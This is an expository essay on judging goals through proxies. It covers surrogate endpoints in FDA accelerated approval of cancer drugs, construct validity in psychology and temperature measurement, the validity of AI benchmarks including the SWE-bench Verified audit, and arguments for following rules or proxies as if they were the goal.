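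These powers don't guarantee a result. In 2026 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment, after tumours responded in 24.2 per cent of 91 patients. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives* reports that complete survival data should arrive in 2030, but Replimune expects its current money to last only into early 2027. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found that hundreds of studies the FDA had ordered for products already on sale were delayed, some by more than ten years. These include studies of products that did not come through accelerated approval. A government spokesperson told KFF Health News that delays can have legitimate reasons and don't show that a product is unsafe or ineffective.

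The pathway also covers only some uses of proxies. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a finding that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. The special rules on confirmatory trials don't apply to those approvals.

People sometimes disagree about what would have happened if they had waited. In September 2026 the FDA gave accelerated approval to camizestrant for patients with advanced breast cancer whose blood shows a mutation that makes their hormone treatment less effective. In a trial of 315 such patients, those who switched to camizestrant typically went 16.0 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on their old treatment. But the Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant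 Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026) reports that FDA reviewers pointed out the trial hadn't tested whether switching at the first sign of the mutation was better than switching when a scan showed progression. The FDA's advisers reportedly voted 6 to 3 that the balance of benefits and risks was unfavourable. The FDA approved the drug anyway and required confirmatory studies.

### How much time the proxies save

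Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to regular approval. The median time between the two approvals was 3.1 years. It was 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.59 years when it wasn't. These figures may overstate the time that accelerated approval saves, because companies might finish their trials sooner if they couldn't sell the drug until then.

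Delaying an effective drug by a few years can matter a great deal. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates that approving the breast cancer drug pertuzumab one year earlier could have gained 11,929 years of life in North America. This figure is the typical survival gain of 1.31 years multiplied by the 9,106 patients a year who could have taken the drug, so it assumes that all of them would have received it.

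However, more effective drugs tend to spend less time in the early period. Only a third of the 102 uses had a confirmatory trial that showed a survival benefit. The median gap was 2.15 years for those uses and 3.70 years for the rest. With the earlier values of 6 for the yearly benefit and 2 for the yearly harm, early use gains 2.15 × 6 = 12.9 if a drug works and loses 3.70 × 2 = 7.4 if it doesn't. This raises the threshold from 0.25 to 7.4/20.3, or 0.36.

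The case for acting early also weakens once patients have other options. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the drug company Merck made survival the only primary endpoint in two lung cancer trials, and that a protocol cited a rival drug's accelerated approval as context. In 2025 draft guidance, the FDA also favoured survival as the primary endpoint where feasible.

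### What early access to cancer drugs achieved

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (*BMJ Medicine*, December 2025), Naci, Shahzad and colleagues asked whether accelerated approval had been worth it for patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. For each use, they estimated from insurance claims how many people started treatment before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, or before the end of 2020. They then used survival results from trials to model how long those patients lived and how long they would have lived on the comparison treatment.

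They estimated that 178,708 patients got early access and gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each. Three approvals accounted for 68.4 per cent of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Of the patients, 45.3 per cent received drugs for uses with a survival benefit, 48.2 per cent for uses without one, and 6.5 per cent for uses where the survival benefit was unknown. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 for each year of life gained.

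Defenders of early access can point out that the total gain was large even though fewer than half the patients received a drug with a survival benefit. The threshold formula shows how a few large successes can outweigh many failures. Some of the gains were also cheap, such as in melanoma, where Medicare paid $25,947 for each year of life gained. A standard strict enough to keep out the failures might also have delayed the three best approvals.

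Critics can point out that the other 87 approvals gained only about 24,000 years of life. About 59 per cent of the extra spending went on uses with no survival benefit. The breast cancer drugs cost 4.5 million dollars per year of life gained, and the lymphoma drugs may have shortened lives overall. Naci and colleagues compare the costs with a common US limit of 100,000 to 150,000 dollars per year of life. If Medicare could have bought years of life elsewhere for 150,000 dollars each, the same money would have bought about 134,000.

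Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the FDA could have recognized the best drugs from their early results. The *BMJ Medicine* study didn't test this. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that scored poorly on a standard scale of benefit in their first trials took longer to reach regular approval (3.81 years, compared with 2.37 for the others), which is weak evidence that early results are somewhat informative.

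The estimates could be too high, because Naci and colleagues counted survival gains that were not statistically significant and left out the harm from drugs that didn't work. They could also be too low, because the team assumed no gain where there were no survival data and stopped counting in 2022, when some patients were still alive. The team also didn't measure quality of life.

Research funded by Johnson & Johnson produced a much larger total. The company's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* reports an estimated gain of about 263,000 years of life from 69 treatments between 2006 and 2022. Naci and colleagues object that the research excluded 47 per cent of the eligible approvals, relied partly on non-randomized studies and left out the cost to Medicare. It covered nearly a million patients of all ages, so the average gain was only about three months,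 less than in the *BMJ Medicine* study. The two studies' estimates of how much early access helps a typical patient are therefore closer than their totals suggest.

Both sides could support faster confirmatory trials. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to $178,728 per year of life gained. They also suggest that Medicare could pay less for a drug until a trial confirms its benefit. Medicare would then spend less on drugs whose proxy turns out to be wrong, so a lower chance of success would justify early use.

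## The view that several imperfect proxies can support one another

Researchers can eventually count deaths or look up earnings, but they cannot directly measure how anxious or intelligent a person is. They can study such attributes, called constructs, only through indicators such as questionnaire answers, friends' ratings or sweating palms. Many psychologists hold that these indicators can still justify one another if they agree in the ways that a theory of the attribute predicts.

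### Construct validity

Psychologists often check a test against a criterion, an outcome they accept as the standard. An employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers can check whether high scorers later do the job well. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain what to do when no criterion is good enough. To find out whether a test measures "compulsive rigidity", a psychologist might compare it with a psychiatrist's ratings, but those ratings may be no better than the test. In their example, the psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter.

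Cronbach and Meehl therefore treat "this test measures that attribute" as a scientific hypothesis. Suppose that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That justifies using X to predict sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, further studies support the anxiety interpretation. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and 0.68 with another anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though it probably would correlate with them if it measured ambition.

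Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the theory that connects an attribute to other attributes and to observable results. This theory determines which findings support a test, and a high correlation doesn't always do so. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. Coaching that raises a pupil's scores counts in favour of the test if it also improves their thinking at school, and against the test if it raises only the scores, as with the drilled pupils.

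A failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. A psychologist attached to a test could blame the theory every time. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who revises the theory must check the revision against new data, and that practitioners shouldn't base final decisions on the test in the meantime.

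They also want psychologists to estimate *how* valid a test is. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36 per cent. The share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

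### Measuring temperature without a standard

Cronbach and Meehl's model for this process is the history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang later studied in *Inventing Temperature*. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water. People found the first thermometers credible because they roughly agreed with touch, and came to trust them more than touch because they were more consistent.

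However, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book compare three thermometers that all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter would have had to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which nobody could know without a thermometer that was already correct.

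In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. One situation can't have two temperatures, so he required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Two mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass, for instance, should give the same reading. Air thermometers agreed with one another more closely than other types did. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this was not a final proof, because Regnault could always have varied something else. He also didn't show that air expands evenly with temperature, since every air thermometer could have been wrong in the same way.

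Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". As The HPS Podcast explains it, people begin an inquiry from an imperfect position and use the results to correct it. Thermometers helped people find regularities, such as the relation between a gas's temperature and its pressure. Physicists then developed the kinetic theory, which explained why mercury expands when it gets hotter.

Cronbach and Meehl think that intelligence tests developed in a similar way to measures of temperature. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for something that was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding the child back. But the comparison makes psychology look more advanced than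 it was. Cronbach and Meehl admit that its theories are crude, and it had nothing like the kinetic theory to explain how intelligence produces test scores.

The best case for relying on agreement comes from measuring temperatures too high for ordinary thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". The agreement was a strength because the methods used different physical processes, so they were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

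### What three correlations can show

If the errors in three proxies are independent, a psychologist can even calculate how closely each proxy tracks an attribute that nobody can observe. Suppose the attribute is anxiety, and the proxies are a questionnaire (1), a friend's rating (2) and a measure of sweating (3). Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be their correlations with anxiety. If each proxy is related to anxiety by a straight line plus an independent error, the proxies correlate with one another only because they all reflect anxiety:

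*r*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂, *r*₁₃ = *a*₁*a*₃, *r*₂₃ = *a*₂*a*₃.

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels *a*₂ and *a*₃, leaving

*r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃ = *a*₁².

Suppose that *r*₁₂ is 0.48, *r*₁₃ is 0.40 and *r*₂₃ is 0.30. Then *a*₁² is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the questionnaire's correlation with anxiety is 0.8. The correlation is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 for the friend's rating and 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 for sweating. The best weighted average of all three has a correlation of 0.85, higher than the questionnaire's, because independent errors partly cancel out.

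Now suppose the friend relies partly on what the person says about themselves, so the questionnaire and the friend tend to make the same mistakes. The true correlations with anxiety are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, but the shared mistakes raise *r*₁₂ from 0.48 to 0.60. The calculation now gives 0.89 for the questionnaire, 0.67 for the friend and 0.45 for sweating. It overstates the accuracy of the two proxies that share mistakes and understates that of the independent one.

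The psychologist could detect this with a fourth proxy. If all the errors are independent, *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ should equal *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄. Suppose the fourth proxy has independent errors and a correlation of 0.7 with anxiety. Then *r*₃₄ is 0.35 and *r*₂₄ is 0.42, so the first product is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 and the second is 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168. Because the products differ, the errors are not all independent.

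An error that all the proxies share is much harder to find. Suppose the psychologist uses three questionnaires, and people differ in how willing they are to admit to their problems. What the questionnaires have in common is then a mixture, such as

0.6 × anxiety + 0.8 × willingness to admit problems,

where the two parts are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the correlations between the questionnaires are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, the calculation still gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, but these are correlations with the mixture. The questionnaires' correlations with anxiety are only 0.48, 0.36 and 0.30, while their correlations with willingness are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.40. The psychologist has mostly measured willingness. The best weighted average has a correlation of only 0.51 with anxiety, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all three share. A fourth questionnaire with the same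 fault would pass the check.

### Separating an attribute from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, propose a way to find errors of this kind. Every test combines an attribute with a method, and scores can reflect either. They recommend measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods. If a psychologist measures anxiety and honesty, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings, four things should be true:

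- The two measures of anxiety have a substantial correlation.
- That correlation is higher than the one between the anxiety questionnaire and friends' ratings of honesty.
- It is also higher than the correlation between the two questionnaires.
- The relation between anxiety and honesty looks similar whichever method the psychologist uses.

Agreement between measures of the same attribute is called convergent validity. The other three conditions concern discriminant validity, which is how far measures of one attribute differ from measures of others. If answers to the questionnaires mostly reflected people's willingness to admit problems, the anxiety questionnaire might agree better with the honesty questionnaire than with friends' ratings of anxiety.

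Campbell and Fiske found that existing tests often did badly. In a 1934 study, pupils rated their classmates on qualities such as courtesy and honesty, and took a word-association test of the same qualities. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 with each other, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the honesty test. One likely reason is a halo effect, in which people who think well of someone rate them highly on everything.

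A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests of memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of people's mental states. These three correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated slightly more strongly, at between 0.29 and 0.40, with different kinds of subtest from an ordinary test of mental ability. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate attribute.

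This approach works only if the methods of measurement are independent enough, which Campbell and Fiske say is a matter of degree. If two methods overlap, every correlation between them rises, including those between different attributes. A psychologist can still check whether measures of the same attribute correlate more strongly than measures of different attributes, but can't take the size of the correlation at face value.

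### Whether the attribute exists

Proxies can be correlated even when they don't measure a common attribute. Suppose education leads to more prestigious jobs, which lead to higher incomes. The correlations are 0.6 between education and job prestige, 0.5 between prestige and income, and 0.3 between education and income. A sociologist who uses all three as proxies for "social status" could apply the three-indicator formula to job prestige and get 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1. Prestige would appear to measure status perfectly, although the example contains only a chain of causes and no such attribute.

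Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. They think psychologists have focused too much on correlation and meaning, and too little on what exists and what causes what. On their definition, the thermometer was a valid measure if temperature was real and made the mercury expand, regardless of what other instruments read.

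Defenders of construct validity can accept the definition but point out that it gives no way to check whether a test meets it. Regnault couldn't inspect temperature to see whether it caused the readings. Cronbach and Meehl also ask which constructs "account for variance in test performance", which sounds like a question about causes. But the objection should change what evidence psychologists look for. More correlations among questionnaires can't rule out a chain of causes like the sociologist's, whereas an experiment that makes people more anxious and raises their scores is direct evidence that anxiety affects the scores.

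Another reply is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. If anxiety caused 1 per cent of the variation in a questionnaire's scores, the questionnaire would meet both conditions but be useless for most purposes. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that it is valid but very imprecise, but then people who want a proxy need to know more than whether it is valid. Some defenders of the causal view also claim that validity is unconditional. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) questions this claim. An English vocabulary test might measure verbal ability among native speakers but mostly measure years of study among recent immigrants.

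In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden limit their own causal view. An attribute may explain why scores differ between people without explaining why one person's score changes. Even if anxious patients score higher than calm ones, a doctor needs separate evidence before treating a fall in one patient's score as a sign of recovery.

### Validation in practice

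The philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron think that mutual support among proxies is defensible in theory but doesn't give well-being researchers valid measures in practice. They say these researchers rely on a narrow set of statistical tests and mostly ignore philosophical questions about what they are measuring.

Suppose people's answers to a life-satisfaction questionnaire barely change after they become seriously ill. If well-being consists of how people judge their own lives, the result may show that people adapt well to illness. If well-being also includes being able to do worthwhile things, the questionnaire may fail to detect a large loss. A researcher with no theory of well-being can't say whether the result counts for or against the questionnaire.

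Researchers could reply that they claim to measure only people's feelings and judgements about their lives, and leave it to philosophers to decide how much of well-being these make up. But Alexandrova and Haybron already limit their criticism to measures of such states, which every theory of well-being treats as relevant. A better reply is that the researchers are at fault, not the method. They could make predictions from explicit theories of satisfaction, and revise both the theories and the questionnaires when predictions fail. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, similarly wants psychologists to follow Cronbach and Meehl more closely. He says few have used networks of predictions to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

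The history of temperature is less encouraging when the goal is well-being. Physicists were willing to change their theories in response to thermometer readings, but some moral philosophers think that observation can't settle what makes a life go well. On their view, researchers could use a theory of well-being to improve questionnaires, but couldn't use the results to correct the theory.

### AI benchmarks as proxies for ability

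AI developers face the same problem when they assess how well a language model reasons. They use benchmarks, sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, 35.2 per cent compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

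They examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It uses grade-school word problems to measure mathematical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score might not reflect poor reasoning. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the original problems in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school maths, but that it is less clear what the scores show about logical reasoning in general.

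When a second expert reviewed a sample of 46 articles from the review, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also assessed what the articles reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its creators never argued that it was.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly by adapting Campbell and Fiske's approach. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They then excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. Among the rest, safety benchmarks often agreed poorly with others that were supposed to measure the same thing. Benchmarks for abilities agreed well, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another.

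As with the pupils' ratings, the method sometimes mattered more than the attribute. Two benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models similarly, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model marked the answers, sharing a concept made no detectable difference.

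The approach also identified a bias benchmark, BBQ, that may be mislabeled. BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also have failed to notice that the passage doesn't say. Accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias, so better reasoning could make a model look less biased. Desai and colleagues say that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

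These correlations don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Children with longer arms tend to have longer legs because both grow with age. More advanced models may likewise be better at both reasoning and recalling facts, and Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability. Poor agreement among safety benchmarks isn't always a fault, since safety may have several parts that need not correlate.

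### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Correlations between benchmarks can fail to reveal errors that are obvious to someone who reads the questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed the unsuitable ones.

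OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded particular details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
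- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

This comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Differences between the best models were therefore weak evidence of which was better at coding. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

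OpenAI also found errors that raise scores. Each of the three models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems were probably in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had already learned about the setting from the software's release notes.

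The audit covered only problems that an OpenAI model had often failed, so the 59.4 per cent rate doesn't apply to the other 362. It was also much more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones. Even so, it shows the value of Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to look at how people go wrong on a test as well as at their scores. If pupils fail a maths test because they misread the questions, their low marks are weaker evidence about their maths ability. A test that rejects every correct solution can leave the ranking of models unchanged, so comparing rankings across benchmarks wouldn't reveal the fault.

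OpenAI recommended switching to a similar benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

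Both benchmarks take their tasks from past changes to real software and use tests that programmers wrote to check those changes. Their scores could agree closely because the benchmarks share faults, just as three questionnaires could agree because they all depend on people's willingness to admit problems. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. Agreement between scores on those tasks and on the older benchmarks would be better evidence of coding ability, because their errors are more likely to be independent.

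## The view that a proxy should be followed as if it were the goal

A state that wants only responsible people to drive can set a minimum age of sixteen, which is simpler than asking an official to judge every applicant's character. Age is only a rough proxy for responsibility, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and some forty-year-olds don't. But an examiner still has to turn away an unusually sensible fifteen-year-old, even though nobody thinks that being sixteen matters for its own sake.

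On the views discussed so far, people should use a proxy only as far as it serves the goal. Some people think it can be better to stop considering the goal and follow the proxy, even when the proxy seems to give the wrong answer. They argue that people who keep considering the goal often do worse overall than people who don't.

### Entrenched rules

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalizations that fit their purposes imperfectly. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule covers too much because it keeps out well-behaved guide dogs, and too little because it doesn't mention bears. A waiter who treats it as a rule of thumb will admit the guide dog and refuse the bear. If the waiter instead refuses the guide dog because the rule says "no dogs", the rule is entrenched, meaning that people follow it even when it fails to serve its purpose.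 Schauer mentions a badly drafted US law that required people to file a document "before December 31". The Supreme Court treated people who filed on 31 December as late.

One of Schauer's reasons for following such rules is that people who are free to set a rule aside will correct some of its mistakes but also make new ones. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims for disability benefit, and a simple rule gives the wrong answer in 120 of them. If skilled assessors judged every claim on its merits, they would get 60 wrong, while unskilled assessors would get 200 wrong. If a share *s* of the claims goes to skilled assessors, the number of mistakes without the rule is

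60*s* + 200(1 − *s*) = 200 − 140*s*.

This is below 120 only if *s* is more than 80/140, or about 57 per cent. If half the claims go to skilled assessors, there will be 130 mistakes without the rule, so the office should keep the rule even though it makes the skilled assessors' decisions worse.

The office could let only the skilled assessors depart from the rule, which would cut the mistakes to 30 + 60 = 90. But it may not know who they are, and the assessors may not know either. If all the unskilled assessors think they are skilled, the total goes back up to 130. The compromise beats the rule only if fewer than three-quarters of the unskilled assessors overrate themselves. Schauer similarly warns that decision-makers may underestimate how often they are wrong.

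The count also gives every mistake equal weight. If a typical mistake under the rule did twice as much harm as a typical mistake of judgement, the rule's 120 mistakes would do as much harm as 240 mistakes of judgement, and the office would do better without the rule even if every assessor were unskilled.

Schauer's other main reason is that a decision-maker may lack the authority to depart from a rule. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress correctly thought that thirty-five would serve the purpose better, many people would say that it had no right to ignore the text. This reason doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes, so it can still apply when a goal can't be measured. The benefits office can compare 120 mistakes with 130 only if it eventually finds out which claims were valid.

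Schauer thinks the consequences of following a rule can sometimes justify breaking it. In his account of American law, judges usually follow a rule unless they see a very strong reason not to. They look for such a reason briefly rather than investigating each case in full, so they leave many slightly wrong results in place but correct some outrageous ones.

### Why animals want food

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet animals also want other things. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that an animal that fully understood how its actions affected its descendants would do best to care only about them. Real animals lack this understanding. People, for example, aren't born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth, or how the chance varies with age and health.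 A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but it is very unlikely to give the animal knowledge of vitamin A.

In the model, an animal can eat or go without. Its chance of surviving to reproduce is *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. It gets a signal about each chance, but must use the same method to turn both signals into estimates, so it can't allow for one signal being less reliable than the other. If surviving has a utility of 1 and eating has an extra utility of *y*, the animal eats when

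*y* + its estimate of *p* > its estimate of *q*.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly, perhaps by seeing how dangerous the food is to reach. The value of *q* is always one-third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal with no appetite (*y* = 0) survives 50 per cent of the time, the same as if it always ate. The best value of *y* is one-third. The animal then eats unless going without seems better by more than a third, and it survives 52.5 per cent of the time. If it knew that *q* was one-third, it would survive 55.6 per cent of the time and would not need an appetite.

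The appetite helps by correcting the animal's mistakes in close cases. When its two estimates are equal, *p* is one-half on average and *q* is really one-third, so it should eat. When *q* seems to be greater by a third, *p* is one-third on average, so it should be indifferent. The best strength for an appetite therefore depends on how the animal misjudges close cases, not on how valuable food is. An animal that perfectly understood the consequences of eating wouldn't need to enjoy food, even though it would starve without food.

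Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why a desire might be stronger in some settings than in others. A hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is quite likely to be right, because he can learn about the current hazards. Someone who thinks food is so plentiful that the steak in front of them doesn't matter is less likely to be right, because a famine could still come next year. Selection would therefore favour a stronger pull towards food that is already there, which they suggest is why people find cashews harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. By the same reasoning, an office should make a rule more binding for decisions that its staff judge badly.

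This argument supports something closer to Schauer's quick look than to an absolute rule, since the animal still refuses food when its estimate of *q* is high enough. It also depends on natural selection continuing to correct appetites that serve the goal poorly, which happens because animals with such appetites leave fewer descendants. The correction can lag behind changes in the environment, which is one reason many people now struggle not to eat too much. No similar process automatically corrects a ministry that starts to value test scores for their own sake.

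### Hiring someone with a different goal

An employer can choose someone who cares about one part of the goal for its own sake. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet model a company whose owners want both profits and social impact. The manager divides the budget between the two and knows more than the owners about how much the money would add to each. The owners can measure profits well but impact badly. If they tie the manager's pay to profits, he makes better use of what he knows about profits but spends too little on impact. Rewarding measured impact would encourage him to improve the measure instead of the impact itself.

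The owners can correct this by hiring a manager who cares more about impact than they do. Suppose they want half the budget to go to impact on average, the correlation between measured and true results is 0.9 for profits and 0.1 for impact, and every other quantity in the model is 1. With a fixed salary, a manager who shares the owners' preferences would spend half the budget on impact. Under the best contract the owners can offer him, he spends only 37 per cent on average. The best manager to hire is one who would spend 70 per cent on impact with a fixed salary. The owners can then tie his pay more closely to profits, and he spends 50 per cent on impact on average.

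The owners gain from this only if they can measure one result better than the other. If both measures are equally bad, they should hire someone who shares their preferences. Chaigneau and colleagues use the same argument to conclude that a company that can measure a product's cost better than its quality should choose a product manager who cares too much about quality.

The result is theoretical, and the basic model assumes that owners can see what a manager cares about. A manager who cares far too much about impact would do worse than an unbiased one. The owners also have to keep the overall goal in mind, since otherwise they couldn't tell how much bias was useful. The argument therefore supports having a manager pursue one part of the goal while the owners keep track of the whole.

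### The charge of rule worship

If a rule matters only because it usually serves some purpose, and someone knows that breaking it this time would serve the purpose better, they seem to have no reason left to follow it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people who follow it anyway of "rule worship". His objection resembles the swamping argument about knowledge, since in both a proxy should count for nothing once the goal is known.

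Schauer responds to a similar objection from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who thinks a judge shouldn't be the instrument of an immoral result. Schauer points out that judges make many decisions, and asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand to one that leads to ten. Someone who is sure a case is an exception may be one of the overconfident people whose mistakes the rule is there to prevent.

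But Smart was asking about someone who *knows* that breaking the rule would be better. Schauer grants, for the sake of argument, that such a person should break it. He thinks whoever designs the system may still be right to stop them, and calls this the "asymmetry of authority". An assessor who is certain that a claim is valid might be right to approve it against the rule, while the office is also right to discourage all its assessors from doing so. This is a good defence of the office's policy, but it doesn't answer Smart's objection in the assessor's case.

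The office could punish every departure from the rule, but Schauer thinks people will be reluctant to punish someone whose decision turned out well. He suggests a severe penalty only for departures that turn out badly. If an assessor gains 1 from a correct departure and loses 9 from a mistaken one, she will depart only when she is more than 90 per cent sure she is right. This works only if someone later discovers whether she was right, so the office cannot use it when nobody can observe the goal.

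Schauer's defence is weakest when the same person makes the rule and applies it. He says rules have little or no role in that situation, though he also thinks it can be reasonable for someone to bind herself to a rule in advance because she expects to be overconfident later. For example, a person who has decided not to drive after drinking may do better not to reconsider after the second glass.

### Forgetting what the proxy was for

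People who follow a proxy for long enough may come to value it for its own sake, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "displacement of goals". For example, officials may first follow a procedure because it helps the public and later care about the procedure itself. Goldman and Olsson have a similar idea, that people come to value reliable thinking independently of its results, but Merton saw the change he described as a fault in bureaucracies.

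Management researchers use the term "surrogation" for a related mistake, which is to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Suppose a company uses a survey to judge whether its customers are satisfied, and the score rises by 4 points while the number of complaints doubles. A manager who sees the score as one sign of satisfaction will want to know why it disagrees with the complaints, but one who makes this mistake will conclude that customers are happier.

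In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) predicted that managers would be more likely to confuse a measure with the strategy behind it if their pay depended on one measure of the strategy rather than several. Their two experiments supported this prediction. Having to think about what several measures have in common may help a manager keep the strategy in mind.

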